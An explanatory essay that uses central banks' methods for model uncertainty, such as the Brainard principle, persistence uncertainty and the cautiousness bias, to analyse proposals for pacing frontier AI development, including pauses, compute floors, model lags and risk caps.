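# What central banking's handling of model uncertainty offers AI risk decisions

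## The decision problem in central banks and in AI policy

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, chiefly by setting a short-term interest rate. Its staff forecast the economy with mathematical models, and the officials who vote on the rate know that those models are wrong in ways they cannot fully list. Economists call this model uncertainty and have worked on it for about sixty years. Central banks cope with it in four main ways. They change the rate less when they are unsure of its effects (the Brainard principle, after the economist William Brainard). They look for rules that work tolerably well even if the model is badly wrong (robust control). They estimate how commercial banks would fare in a specified disaster (stress tests), and they make public statements about their future policy (forward guidance).

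Governments and AI companies face a decision with some of the same features. They must choose how fast to let AI systems improve, when to require extra safeguards, and what to tell the public. Nobody has a trusted model of what any of these choices will do. Few researchers have compared the two fields directly, so the case for borrowing from central banks rests largely on inference from separate work by economists and AI researchers.

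### What a central bank controls

Congress requires the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, to pursue maximum sustainable employment and price stability. Its Federal Open Market Committee votes on the policy instrument, a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. That rate affects employment and prices only through several steps. When it rises, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, so households and firms put off some spending, and firms with weaker sales hire less and raise their prices more slowly.

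Each step takes time. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage keeps making the same payments until it moves house or refinances, and many wages change only once a year. Milton Friedman called these delays "long and variable lags". Economists often estimate that a rate change takes a year or more to have its main effect on inflation, and the delay varies with how much debt carries a fixed rate and what people already expected. So the committee has to act on a forecast, and it makes several more moves before it learns whether the first was right.

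Economists write the committee's aims as a loss function, a formula for the cost of missing them. The usual one is quadratic:

L = (π − 2)² + λx²

Here π is inflation in per cent, 2 is the target, and x is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its sustainable level. The weight λ is how much the committee minds an output gap relative to an inflation miss. Because the misses are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and an overshoot counts as much as an undershoot of the same size.

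Set λ to zero for simplicity. Suppose staff expect inflation of f if the bank does nothing, each point of extra interest r lowers inflation by b, and a random shock e, with average zero and variance σ², comes on top. The expected loss is then

E[(f − br + e − 2)²] = (f − br − 2)² + σ²

The bank cannot change the variance of the shocks, σ², so its best move is r = (f − 2)/b, whatever their size. If staff forecast 4 per cent inflation and each point of interest removes half a point of it, the bank should raise the rate by four points. This property is called certainty equivalence, because the best policy is the one that treats the forecast as certain. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* works through a longer-horizon version, in which larger shocks raise the expected loss but do not change the policy response.

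The result holds only with a quadratic loss, a linear model and a known b. If the bank is unsure of b, a bigger move adds variance, which is the basis of the Brainard principle. If the bank doubts the model as a whole, QuantEcon shows that a modified form of certainty equivalence survives, but the bank must deliberately slant its forecasts towards the worst case.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The noise e is the mildest kind of uncertainty a central bank faces. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent call it risk, meaning unknown outcomes with known probabilities, and separate it from two harder kinds. An ordinary oil-price shock is an example. Nobody knows whether one will come this winter, but decades of data show how often they come and how large they tend to be.

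Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the strength of a known link. A central bank may be confident that higher interest rates lower inflation but not know whether a one-point increase lowers it by 0.2 points or 0.8. Hansen and Sargent treat each possible value of the parameter as a separate model, with the decision maker's beliefs spread across those values. A bank that trusts those beliefs can average over them, which leaves it with only a more complicated form of risk.

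A central bank faces ambiguity when it does not know how much weight to give competing models. In 2021, prices could have been rising because of blocked supply chains, which would clear without intervention, or because of excess spending, which would not. Each explanation had a usable model, but the data available at the time were not enough to determine how much weight either deserved.

A misspecified model is wrong in ways its users have not identified, and every model under consideration can be misspecified at once. The inflation of the 1970s is the standard example. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* recounts the economist Athanasios Orphanides's 1999 argument that growth in the economy's productive capacity had slowed without anyone recognising it, so policymakers saw idle capacity that did not exist and kept policy too loose.

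Central banks tend to discuss the milder kinds of uncertainty. Amaral, Ehlers and colleagues surveyed 12 central banks, mostly in the Americas, in 2025 for *Monetary policy decision-making and communication under high uncertainty*. Most of the banks said their models of monetary policy were least certain about the link between the output gap and prices. The next most common answers were the effect of exchange rates on prices and the strength of monetary policy itself, which is b in the formula above. Policy boards talked most about "known unknowns" and rarely about unknown unknowns.

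### Benchmarks nobody can observe

The output gap in the loss function depends on the level of output an economy can sustain, which nobody can measure. The same is true of the neutral interest rate, at which policy neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down, and of the natural rate of unemployment, below which inflation tends to rise. Economists estimate all three from models and past data, and nearly every guide to setting the policy rate depends on at least one of them.

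First estimates of the US output gap have a poor record. Money and Banking compared them with current estimates for 111 quarters from 1993 onwards and found an average revision of 1.2 percentage points, often at least as large as the gap itself. In 21 of those quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign. The errors also persist. From 2002 to 2014 every first estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average, and during the inflation surge that began in 2021 the estimates showed slack, though economists now believe output was above potential. A bank that treats such errors as random noise will misjudge the state of the economy for years. The margins of error around each estimate don't reflect this risk, because statisticians compute them assuming the model is right.

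AI is now making these benchmarks harder to estimate. Spending on data centres, chips and software contributed about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026, just short of the 1999 peak. So far this spending has acted as extra demand, which normally calls for higher rates. If AI later raises what the economy can produce, that is extra supply, which calls for lower rates. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that this mixture raises the risk of "policy miscalibration", according to Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher*. If AI lifts productivity growth and the Federal Reserve misses it, the committee will tighten policy in response to an expansion it should welcome. If AI disappoints after the investment boom, the committee will have overestimated the economy's capacity and kept rates too low, as it did in the 1970s.

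Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth under different scenarios for AI progress. Disagreement about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy accounted for about 16 per cent of the spread in their forecasts for 2030, some 50 times the share due to disagreement about how capable AI would become. This suggests that the economists had more trouble predicting the technology's effects than predicting the technology itself.

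### Slowing or pausing AI

An AI regulator's problem has the same parts as a central bank's, though the analogy is imperfect. The instrument might be a limit on training runs or a rule about how a company uses its computing power ("compute"). The aims are to gain AI's benefits and to avoid catastrophe, above all a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the counterpart of b is the productivity of safety research. Delay helps only if researchers use the extra months to improve protection, and nobody has measured how much protection each month adds. The analogy is weakest for the loss function. A central bank can correct an inflation miss in later years, while the loss of control that worries AI researchers is irreversible, and a symmetric quadratic loss function describes it badly.

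The current debate on slowing down, or "pacing", took shape in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, which is a weaker demand than a slowdown.

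Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further that autumn, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI's use in improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one, and that Amodei also wants the government to have the power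 to block training or releases. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, which it may lengthen. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers the most detailed set of options, four in all. The group's staff wrote it in about a week and call it tentative. Gan sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each option.

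| Option | Rule, with the group's example figures | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70 per cent of compute serves customers and 25 per cent goes to published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and the published research |
| Model lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model the researchers use |
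| Risk cap | At most 1 per cent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, move to the floors or the lag, and end with the cap, which it thinks is best if regulators can run it well. Of these options, the cap is most like setting policy by the neutral interest rate, because it depends on a quantity that experts can only estimate. The group expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and it worries that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm.

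Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called more generally for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. This principle is more like a central bank's mandate than a policy. "Price stability" also meant little in practice until it had a numerical target.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed expenses that a giant with one family of models can absorb but small firms with many custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen add the usual reply that small models anyone can download and alter carry their own dangers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September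 Sacks told the companies they could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime. Amodei answers that the country needs both liability and regulation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him with approval. Mowshowitz is right on this point, because a lawsuit can compensate people for ordinary harms but not for a catastrophe that leaves no working court.

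Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race but argues that the company winning the race should not decide its speed. Others think the plan is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two. The figures depend on one model of a process nobody has seen, but the reason the delays are short does not depend on that model being exact.

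The most common objection concerns China. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted, because much of China's progress draws on American models. On those figures, the United States could slow down, but only briefly. Another obstacle is legal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post pointed out that no US statute mentions compute allocation or caps on capability, so most of the options on the menu would need an act of Congress.

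### Where to put thresholds, and what to say

Policymakers could slow AI development now or decide in advance what would trigger a slowdown. The think tank IFP, replying to the employees' letter, stressed that delay would sacrifice growth and new medicines, and proposed an "if-then" rule. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and if a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its resources towards spreading existing AI more widely or towards safer research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. The AI Futures Project would trigger aggressive pacing when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to begin sooner, and they warn that by the time everyone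 accepts that AI has reached such a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. A central bank that waits for proof that inflation has taken hold also risks acting too late.

The choice of what to say in public has itself become contentious. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a liability. The warnings have also produced little binding policy so far. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

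## The Brainard principle: acting less when effects are uncertain

Certainty equivalence does not hold when a central bank is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation. The Yale economist William Brainard worked out the consequences in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). For decades central bankers have quoted his advice to do less, often in situations his argument does not cover.

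### Brainard's derivation

Let y be the outcome a policymaker cares about, such as growth in spending, and P the policy instrument, such as the size of a stimulus. Then

y = aP + u

where a is the change in y for each unit of policy, and u is the combined effect of everything else. The policymaker knows neither number but can attach probabilities to both. The effect a has mean ā and variance σ². The other influences u have mean ū and variance s². The target is y*, and the loss is the squared miss. Assume for now that a and u are uncorrelated.

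An expected squared miss is always the square of the average miss plus the variance, so

E[(y − y*)²] = (āP + ū − y*)² + σ²P² + s²

The first term shrinks as policy closes the expected gap. The second grows with the square of P, because P multiplies a number the policymaker is unsure of. The third does not depend on P at all. Differentiating with respect to P and setting the result to zero gives

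2ā(āP + ū − y*) + 2σ²P = 0

and therefore

P = ā(y* − ū)/(ā² + σ²)

If σ is zero, P equals (y* − ū)/ā, which closes the whole gap, as certainty equivalence requires. If σ is above zero, P is smaller and closes only part of the expected gap. Leaving the rest open is better because the loss is squared. Once policy has closed most of the expected gap, closing the small remainder barely reduces the loss, while each further unit of policy adds more variance than the one before.

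The table gives a worked example with an expected gap of 2 and an average effect ā of 1. It omits s², which is the same in every case.

| σ, the uncertainty about the effect | Best move P | Expected shortfall | Loss from the best move | Loss from a full move of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |

Doing nothing gives a loss of 4 in every row. When σ is 1, the typical error about the effect is as large as the effect itself. A full correction is then no better on average than doing nothing, but a half-sized one halves the loss.

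The best move is the fraction 1/(1 + σ²/ā²) of the full move, whatever the size of the gap. This fraction shrinks as uncertainty about the effect grows but never reaches zero, so the formula supports a smaller response but never waiting. The fraction does not depend on the noise s².

According to the 1999 Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, Brainard's analysis also assumes that the policymaker knows the probabilities of the risks and accepts the model's structure. The analysis does not cover ambiguity or misspecification, which are harder kinds of uncertainty.

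The principle advises a smaller move in a single decision, though central bankers often treat it as advice to move slowly. The bank moves gradually only if it gets further attempts. With σ at 0.5, it closes 80 per cent of the gap, then 80 per cent of what remains, and so moves by 1.6, then 0.32, then 0.064. Repeated attempts also give the bank a reason to be bolder, because a large move reveals more about *a* than a small one. Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, weighed this motive to experiment against the motive for caution in a model where the bank learns as it goes. The best policy was usually bolder than Brainard's but milder than that of a bank that ignored its uncertainty.

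### Correlated effects and several instruments

Now suppose that a and u move together, with covariance c. The variance gains a term 2cP, and the best policy becomes

P = (ā(y* − ū) − c)/(ā² + σ²)

A negative c means that policy works best when the rest of the economy is weak. Stimulus might have this property if it puts idle workers and factories back to use. Policy then works partly as insurance, so the policymaker should use more of it. With a gap of 2, ā of 1 and σ of 0.5, a covariance of −0.25 raises the best move from 1.6 to 1.8. A covariance of −1 raises it to 2.4, more than a policymaker with no uncertainty would do. A positive covariance has the opposite effect, because policy then amplifies existing swings. At +0.25 the best move falls to 1.4. If the gap is only 0.1, the same covariance gives −0.12, so the policymaker should push away from the target. *Monetary policy in times of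 uncertainty* (2026), from SBI Research, the research arm of the State Bank of India, highlights this result from Brainard's paper, that it is sometimes best to move in the "wrong" direction.

The presumption in favour of caution therefore holds only if the covariance is small or has the right sign. Brainard knew this in 1967, but people who cite the principle seldom mention it.

Brainard also found that uncertainty changes how many instruments a policymaker should use. Under certainty, a policymaker with one target needs only one instrument. Under uncertainty, the best policy in general uses all the available instruments. Take two instruments, each with an average effect of 1 and σ of 0.5, whose errors are independent. The best policy moves each by about 0.89. Together they close 1.78 of the gap of 2, and the expected loss is 0.44, down from 0.8 with one instrument. A less reliable second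 instrument also helps. If its σ is 1, the policymaker should move the reliable one by 1.33 and the unreliable one by 0.33, for a loss of 0.67. Independent errors partly cancel, which is also why investors hold many shares. If both instruments tend to fall short at the same time, much of the gain disappears.

### When the doubt is about persistence

In Brainard's model the uncertainty multiplies the action, so acting less reduces it. Some uncertainty multiplies the problem instead. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, studied a central bank that does not know how persistent inflation is, meaning how much of this year's inflation carries over into next year. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, sets out the key equation:

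π(t+1) = απ(t) + βy(t) + shock

Here π is inflation measured from its target, y is the output gap, and α is the uncertain persistence of inflation. Uncertainty about α adds variance in proportion to the square of π(t), so next year's inflation is harder to predict the further inflation is from target. The bank can reduce that uncertainty by bringing inflation back quickly. Söderström found that it may therefore be best for the bank to respond more aggressively than it would if it knew α.

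A two-step example, far simpler than Söderström's model, has the same logic. Inflation is 2 points above target. The bank can remove r points now at a cost in lost output of r², and next year's miss will be α(2 − r). If α has mean 1 and variance σ², the expected loss is

r² + (1 + σ²)(2 − r)²

With no uncertainty, the bank should remove 1 point. It should remove 1.11 points when σ is 0.5 and 1.33 points when σ is 1.

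If the bank gave no weight to lost output, it would remove all 2 points whatever the value of σ. Pinkwart notes that Söderström's result also requires some weight on output. An earlier paper by Roger Craine found that even a policymaker with a single goal should act more strongly, and Pinkwart traces the disagreement to the order of two steps. Söderström subtracted the long-run averages from the variables and then assumed that persistence was independent of the shocks. Making that assumption first creates a covariance between persistence and the shocks once the averages are subtracted, so uncertainty changes the best policy even for a bank that cares only about inflation. Here too, the advice depends on a covariance that a central bank would struggle to measure.

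Robert Tetlow, an economist on the Federal Reserve's staff, quantified the argument in *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (2018). He used a small model of the economy and a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap. Policymakers in the model think inflation persistence could be anything from 0.76 to 1, with an average of 0.88. At 1, a temporary shock raises inflation permanently unless the bank responds. Tetlow found that a bank that assumes 0.88 loses almost nothing if the truth is 0.76, but does much worse than it could have done if the truth is 1. It therefore does best to act as if persistence were about 0.94 and respond more strongly to inflation. "Sometimes the cautious response is a more aggressive response", he concluded. A policymaker who refused to put probabilities on the range would plan for 1, which is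 the robust control approach.

Neither economist overturned Brainard's principle in general. Söderström found that uncertainty about the model's other parameters makes the best response milder, and Tetlow reports that uncertainty about many parameters makes the best policy milder or leaves it unchanged. But their results show that a policymaker has to identify which parameter is uncertain before treating uncertainty as a reason to do less.

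### When the public expects caution

Brainard's outcome does not react to what anyone thinks the policymaker will do. Inflation does, because firms and workers set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, added this one feature to Brainard's set-up. In their simplest model,

π = −φr + ε + πᵉ

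where r is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation, φ is its uncertain effect, ε is a shock, and πᵉ is the inflation that the public expected beforehand. The bank takes πᵉ as given and follows Brainard's formula. If φ has mean 1 and variance 0.25, it offsets 80 per cent of whatever gap it sees.

Suppose everyone expects a shock that will add 2 points to inflation. People work out that the bank will offset only 1.6 of it, so they expect inflation to end up 0.4 above target and raise prices and wages accordingly. The bank now faces a gap of 2.4 and offsets 80 per cent of that, leaving 0.48. People anticipate this as well, and the process settles when the gap is 2.5. The bank then raises the rate by 2, as much as if it had ignored its uncertainty, but inflation is still 0.5 above target, so its caution has gained it nothing. If the variance were 1, inflation would end up 2 points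 above target.

Dupraz and colleagues call this a "cautiousness bias". It is a case of time inconsistency, in which a promise that was best when made is no longer best to keep. The bank wants people to believe it will respond in full, but once they have set their prices it prefers to do less, and people anticipate this. Dupraz and colleagues propose appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though such a person will overreact to surprises. The problem may be worst for asset purchases and other unconventional tools, whose effects are the least certain.

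The model assumes that the public knows the true value of φ, which the bank does not, and predicts the bank's behaviour exactly. For shocks that nobody foresees, Brainard's advice still holds. In another version, where people take in news slowly, caution appears to work at first, and expectations drift only later. Few households follow interest-rate policy closely, so this version is probably more realistic. It is also more awkward for a central bank, because the early evidence would favour caution.

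### What central bankers did with the advice

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, popularized Brainard's paper among central bankers in the 1990s. He wrote that the result had never been far from his mind in office and that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Dupraz and colleagues credit him with establishing the modern reading of the paper as a reason for "doing less". Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, gave the popular version in March 2019: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps."

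In August 2018, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell set limits on the Brainard principle, telling the annual central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole that caution was the wrong response in two situations. He said that in a financial crisis, a pledge to do whatever it takes works better than a pledge to take cautious steps, and that when inflation expectations drift, a weak first response could make the drift worse. *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026), an article on the Indian commentary site BasisPoint Insight, recounts the speech and adds that Powell's colleague Philip Jefferson made a similar case in 2024. Jefferson's example was 2008, when the Federal Reserve moved gradually until the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, then abandoned that approach because doing too little had become the greater danger.

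Central bankers' speeches show which arguments they find respectable, but these may not be the arguments that persuade them. In *Policymakers' Uncertainty* (2023), Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues studied near-verbatim transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee's scheduled meetings from 1987 to 2015. Each meeting has a round of discussion about the economy, followed by a round about policy. The researchers used software to find expressions of uncertainty in the first round and match them to topics such as inflation or the real economy. They then scored the language of the second round from dovish (favouring lower rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones). This let them test whether doubts voiced in the first round predicted the stance members took in the second.

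When members expressed one standard deviation more uncertainty about inflation, the committee's stance was 0.18 standard deviations more hawkish, after the researchers controlled for the staff's economic forecasts and public measures of uncertainty. Eight meetings later, or about a year, the interest rate was 0.31 percentage points higher, roughly one and a half times a typical increase. Uncertainty about the real economy went with a looser stance, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the forecasts.

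Brainard's principle does not predict this pattern, because a bank that followed it would respond less in both directions when unsure and would have no reason to lean towards higher rates. Cieslak and colleagues think members feared a small chance of very high inflation and the resulting loss of credibility. The members' expressions of uncertainty did not predict later inflation, so the outcome they feared did not occur in those years. Members who already wanted higher rates may also have talked more about inflation risks, and controls for forecasts can only partly rule that out. Still, the transcripts cover the years when Blinder was in office and the principle was most fashionable, and they give little sign that doubt about inflation made the committee respond less.

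### The late response of 2021–22

Six years after those transcripts end, the committee erred in the other direction. US consumer price inflation had reached 5 per cent by May 2021 and 7 per cent by December. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it by a quarter of a point. From June, as inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent, it raised the rate at four meetings in a row by three-quarters of a point, an increase it had last made in 1994.

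The Federal Reserve's delay in raising interest rates does not look like the attenuation Brainard recommended. A bank following his formula starts at once but moves by less than the full amount. Even when its uncertainty about the effect is as large as the effect itself, it makes half the full move. The Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged for ten months after inflation reached 5 per cent. Officials mostly expected the price rises to fade as supply chains recovered, early estimates of the output gap wrongly showed slack, and the committee had promised to keep rates low until certain conditions were met. The first of these reasons assumed that inflation's persistence was low, whereas Söderström and Tetlow advise leaning towards the worse case on persistence.

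The episode gives only partial support to the cautiousness bias. Households' inflation expectations for the next year rose sharply, and the bank eventually made very large moves. But measures of longer-term expectations moved much less, and by June 2023 inflation had fallen to 3 per cent with unemployment still under 4 per cent. If a slow start had seriously damaged public trust, unemployment should have risen more as inflation fell. However, the bank's later forcefulness may have preserved that trust, and we can't know what would have happened without it.

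### The Reserve Bank of India in 2026

The argument resumed in April 2026, after war in West Asia pushed up oil prices. India buys half its imported crude from the region, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) aims for inflation of 4 per cent, with a tolerance of 2 points either way. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, set out his approach at Princeton University in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges* (2026). He stated Brainard's principle correctly, named inflation persistence as an exception, and warned that a gradual response could make expectations harder to manage. He said the RBI would "wait and watch" for the moment.

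The following month in Zurich, in *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty* (2026), Malhotra summed up the principle as gradualism. His main argument, about the oil shock, was that raising rates sharply against a temporary shock reduces output for no benefit. A central bank should therefore "look through" the first round of price rises and act only if they spread to wages and other costs. He added that waiting too long could unsettle expectations.

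SBI Research answered the Princeton speech with Dupraz and colleagues' model, and noted that four of the RBI's six rate-setters had warned of drifting expectations. It also thought Malhotra might have been making the same point. BasisPoint Insight was more critical, arguing that markets might take visible caution as tolerance of inflation. Its head, Kalyan Ram, was kinder in *Is India's Energy Shock the Same as the Pandemic Shock?* (2026), where he argued that Malhotra was defending the flexibility of India's inflation target as well as his current interest rate.

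In June, after truce talks between the United States and Iran had brought oil prices down, Malhotra called talk of higher rates "premature", according to Business Today's *RBI governor calls rate hike talk ‘premature’ as geopolitical uncertainty persists* (2026). The RBI held its rate again in August. BasisPoint Insight's *RBI Missed a Chance to Rebuild Monetary Space* objected that the shock was unlikely to be temporary, given the bank's own forecast, and that the bank might soon have to raise rates quickly to catch up.

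The RBI raised its rate in October for the first time in four years, and inflation passed 6 per cent that month. On 4 December it raised the rate again, by half a point to 6 per cent. VCCircle's *RBI surprises with outsized 50-basis-point rate hike as inflation risks grow* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the 61 economists in a Reuters poll had expected a quarter-point rise. Malhotra now described price pressures as more entrenched and said that nobody yet knew how far or how long rates would rise. *RBI Governor Malhotra’s 29-word cue for markets and masses* (Natti, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year government bonds jumped to 7.39 per cent within seconds. In *Inflation-Led Outsized Hike* (2026), Dipanwita Mazumdar, an economist at Bank of Baroda, defends the RBI's timing and expects the rate to peak at 6.5 per cent.

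The critics had predicted a long wait followed by an outsized move, but the fact that this happened does not prove that the RBI's caution caused the inflation. Households' inflation expectations for the next three months had already jumped by 0.6 points in a March survey, before Malhotra spoke at Princeton, so the oil shock is the more likely cause of that rise. Food prices and fast economic growth added pressure later. Waiting would also have looked wise if the truce had held oil prices down and the rise had stopped there. The weak point in Malhotra's case was his use of Brainard. The principle concerns uncertainty about how strongly a change in interest rates works, but the RBI was mainly unsure how long inflation would last. Under that kind of uncertainty, Söderström and Tetlow would have a central bank lean towards acting more.

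## Does the Brainard principle favour slowing AI or leaving it alone?

Brainard's formula shrinks a policy towards zero, so the policy it favours depends on what counts as zero. For a central bank, zero is usually the current interest rate, and few people dispute that. In AI policy, zero could mean that nobody builds more capable models, which favours slowing AI, or that nobody regulates them, which favours leaving it alone. Brainard did not write about AI, and the two applications that follow are inferences from his formula with invented numbers, not published results.

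### One formula, two answers

Suppose regulators rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how fast companies build larger and more capable models. At 0 companies build none, and 10 is the pace they would choose on their own. Suppose also that everyone agrees 6 would be the best pace if its effects were certain.

One official treats the pace of scaling as the policy instrument and worries that nobody knows how much harm each unit of scaling does. If her uncertainty about the effect is as large as the effect itself, the formula halves the best pace from 6 to 3. Her colleague treats regulation as the instrument and measures it by how far it cuts the pace below 10. Under certainty he would cut by 4, but he does not know how well rules work, since companies might move abroad or relabel their research. With the same degree of uncertainty, the formula halves his cut to 2, and the best pace is 8.

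| Uncertainty, as a multiple of the average effect | Best pace if scaling is the instrument | Best pace if regulation is the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.2 |

Both columns come from the same expression:

best pace = (6 + vz)/(1 + v)

Here v is the square of the figure in the left-hand column, and z is the pace that counts as no action, either 0 or 10. The result is a weighted average of the best guess and z, with more weight on z when uncertainty is greater. The two officials agree on the best guess and on how uncertain they are, but their advice moves further apart as their uncertainty grows.

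### Which setting is the familiar one?

In Brainard's model, uncertainty about a policy's effect disappears only when the policy is set to zero, so zero represents the setting the policymaker knows most about. Economists estimate the effect of interest rates from past data, and in an ordinary regression the prediction error grows as the proposed setting moves away from the average setting in the data. Zero in the model should therefore correspond to the setting people have most experience with, whatever the law treats as the default. For a central bank, this is usually close to the current rate, because the economy has been through similar rates many times.

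Neither end of the AI scale fits this description well. The pace of fast scaling is familiar, as Gan cites an estimate that the computation used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But an economy with a constant interest rate tends to stay within the range of past experience, whereas scaling at a constant pace keeps producing models with abilities nobody has observed. This favours the official who wants a pace of 3, since a halt at least leaves people with models they know.

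A pause would also be unfamiliar. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might shift to less scrupulous developers or, through a national security exemption, to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A pause too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help.

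The formula can include both doubts. If v₁ measures uncertainty about scaling and v₂ uncertainty about regulation, and the errors are independent, the best pace is

(6 + 10v₂)/(1 + v₁ + v₂)

When v₁ and v₂ are both 1, the answer is 5.3, close to the original best guess. When v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 0.5, it is 3.1, and swapping them gives 7.4. Uncertainty moves the answer far from the best guess only when one doubt is much larger than the other. The doubt about scaling is probably larger for models well beyond today's, because it includes outcomes no one has experienced, while the doubt about a short delay mostly concerns lost benefits and rivals' gains. This modestly favours going slower than the best guess, but it depends on a judgement about AI that doesn't come from Brainard's mathematics.

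### Decisions that nobody can undo

Brainard's squared loss does not depend on whether a mistake can be corrected later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as building on wild land. They showed that someone who will know more later should give extra weight to keeping the choice open, even if they have no dislike of risk. Economists call this extra weight option value.

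*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies the idea to AI in a two-period model. In an example using this set-up, AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period that society uses it. There is a 25 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period, for a net loss of 2. On average it is worth 0.25 per period, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it. The table gives the expected total over both periods, ignoring discounting, for a planner who learns whether AI is harmful before the second period, either because time has passed or because society has used AI.

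| Can society withdraw AI? | What reveals the harm? | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Time | 1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | Only use | 1 | 0.25 |
| No | Time | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No | Only use | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Waiting is better only if AI is irreversible and its dangers become known without anyone using it. In that case, the planner gives up 0.25 in the first period to avoid a one-in-four chance of being stuck with a loss of 2, which is an expected loss of 0.5.

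Gans calls learning from time alone "lab learning" and learning from use "learning by doing". In his model, the chance of detecting harm equals the share of society that adopts AI, so a planner can also choose partial adoption. If AI is irreversible and only use reveals the harm, the best first-period share in the example is three-quarters. If the chance of harm is raised to 35 per cent, AI has a slightly negative expected value on present knowledge, but the best share is still about 46 per cent because the information is worth the expected loss. Gans finds more generally that irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious, but the chance to learn by doing can make a pessimist adopt sooner.

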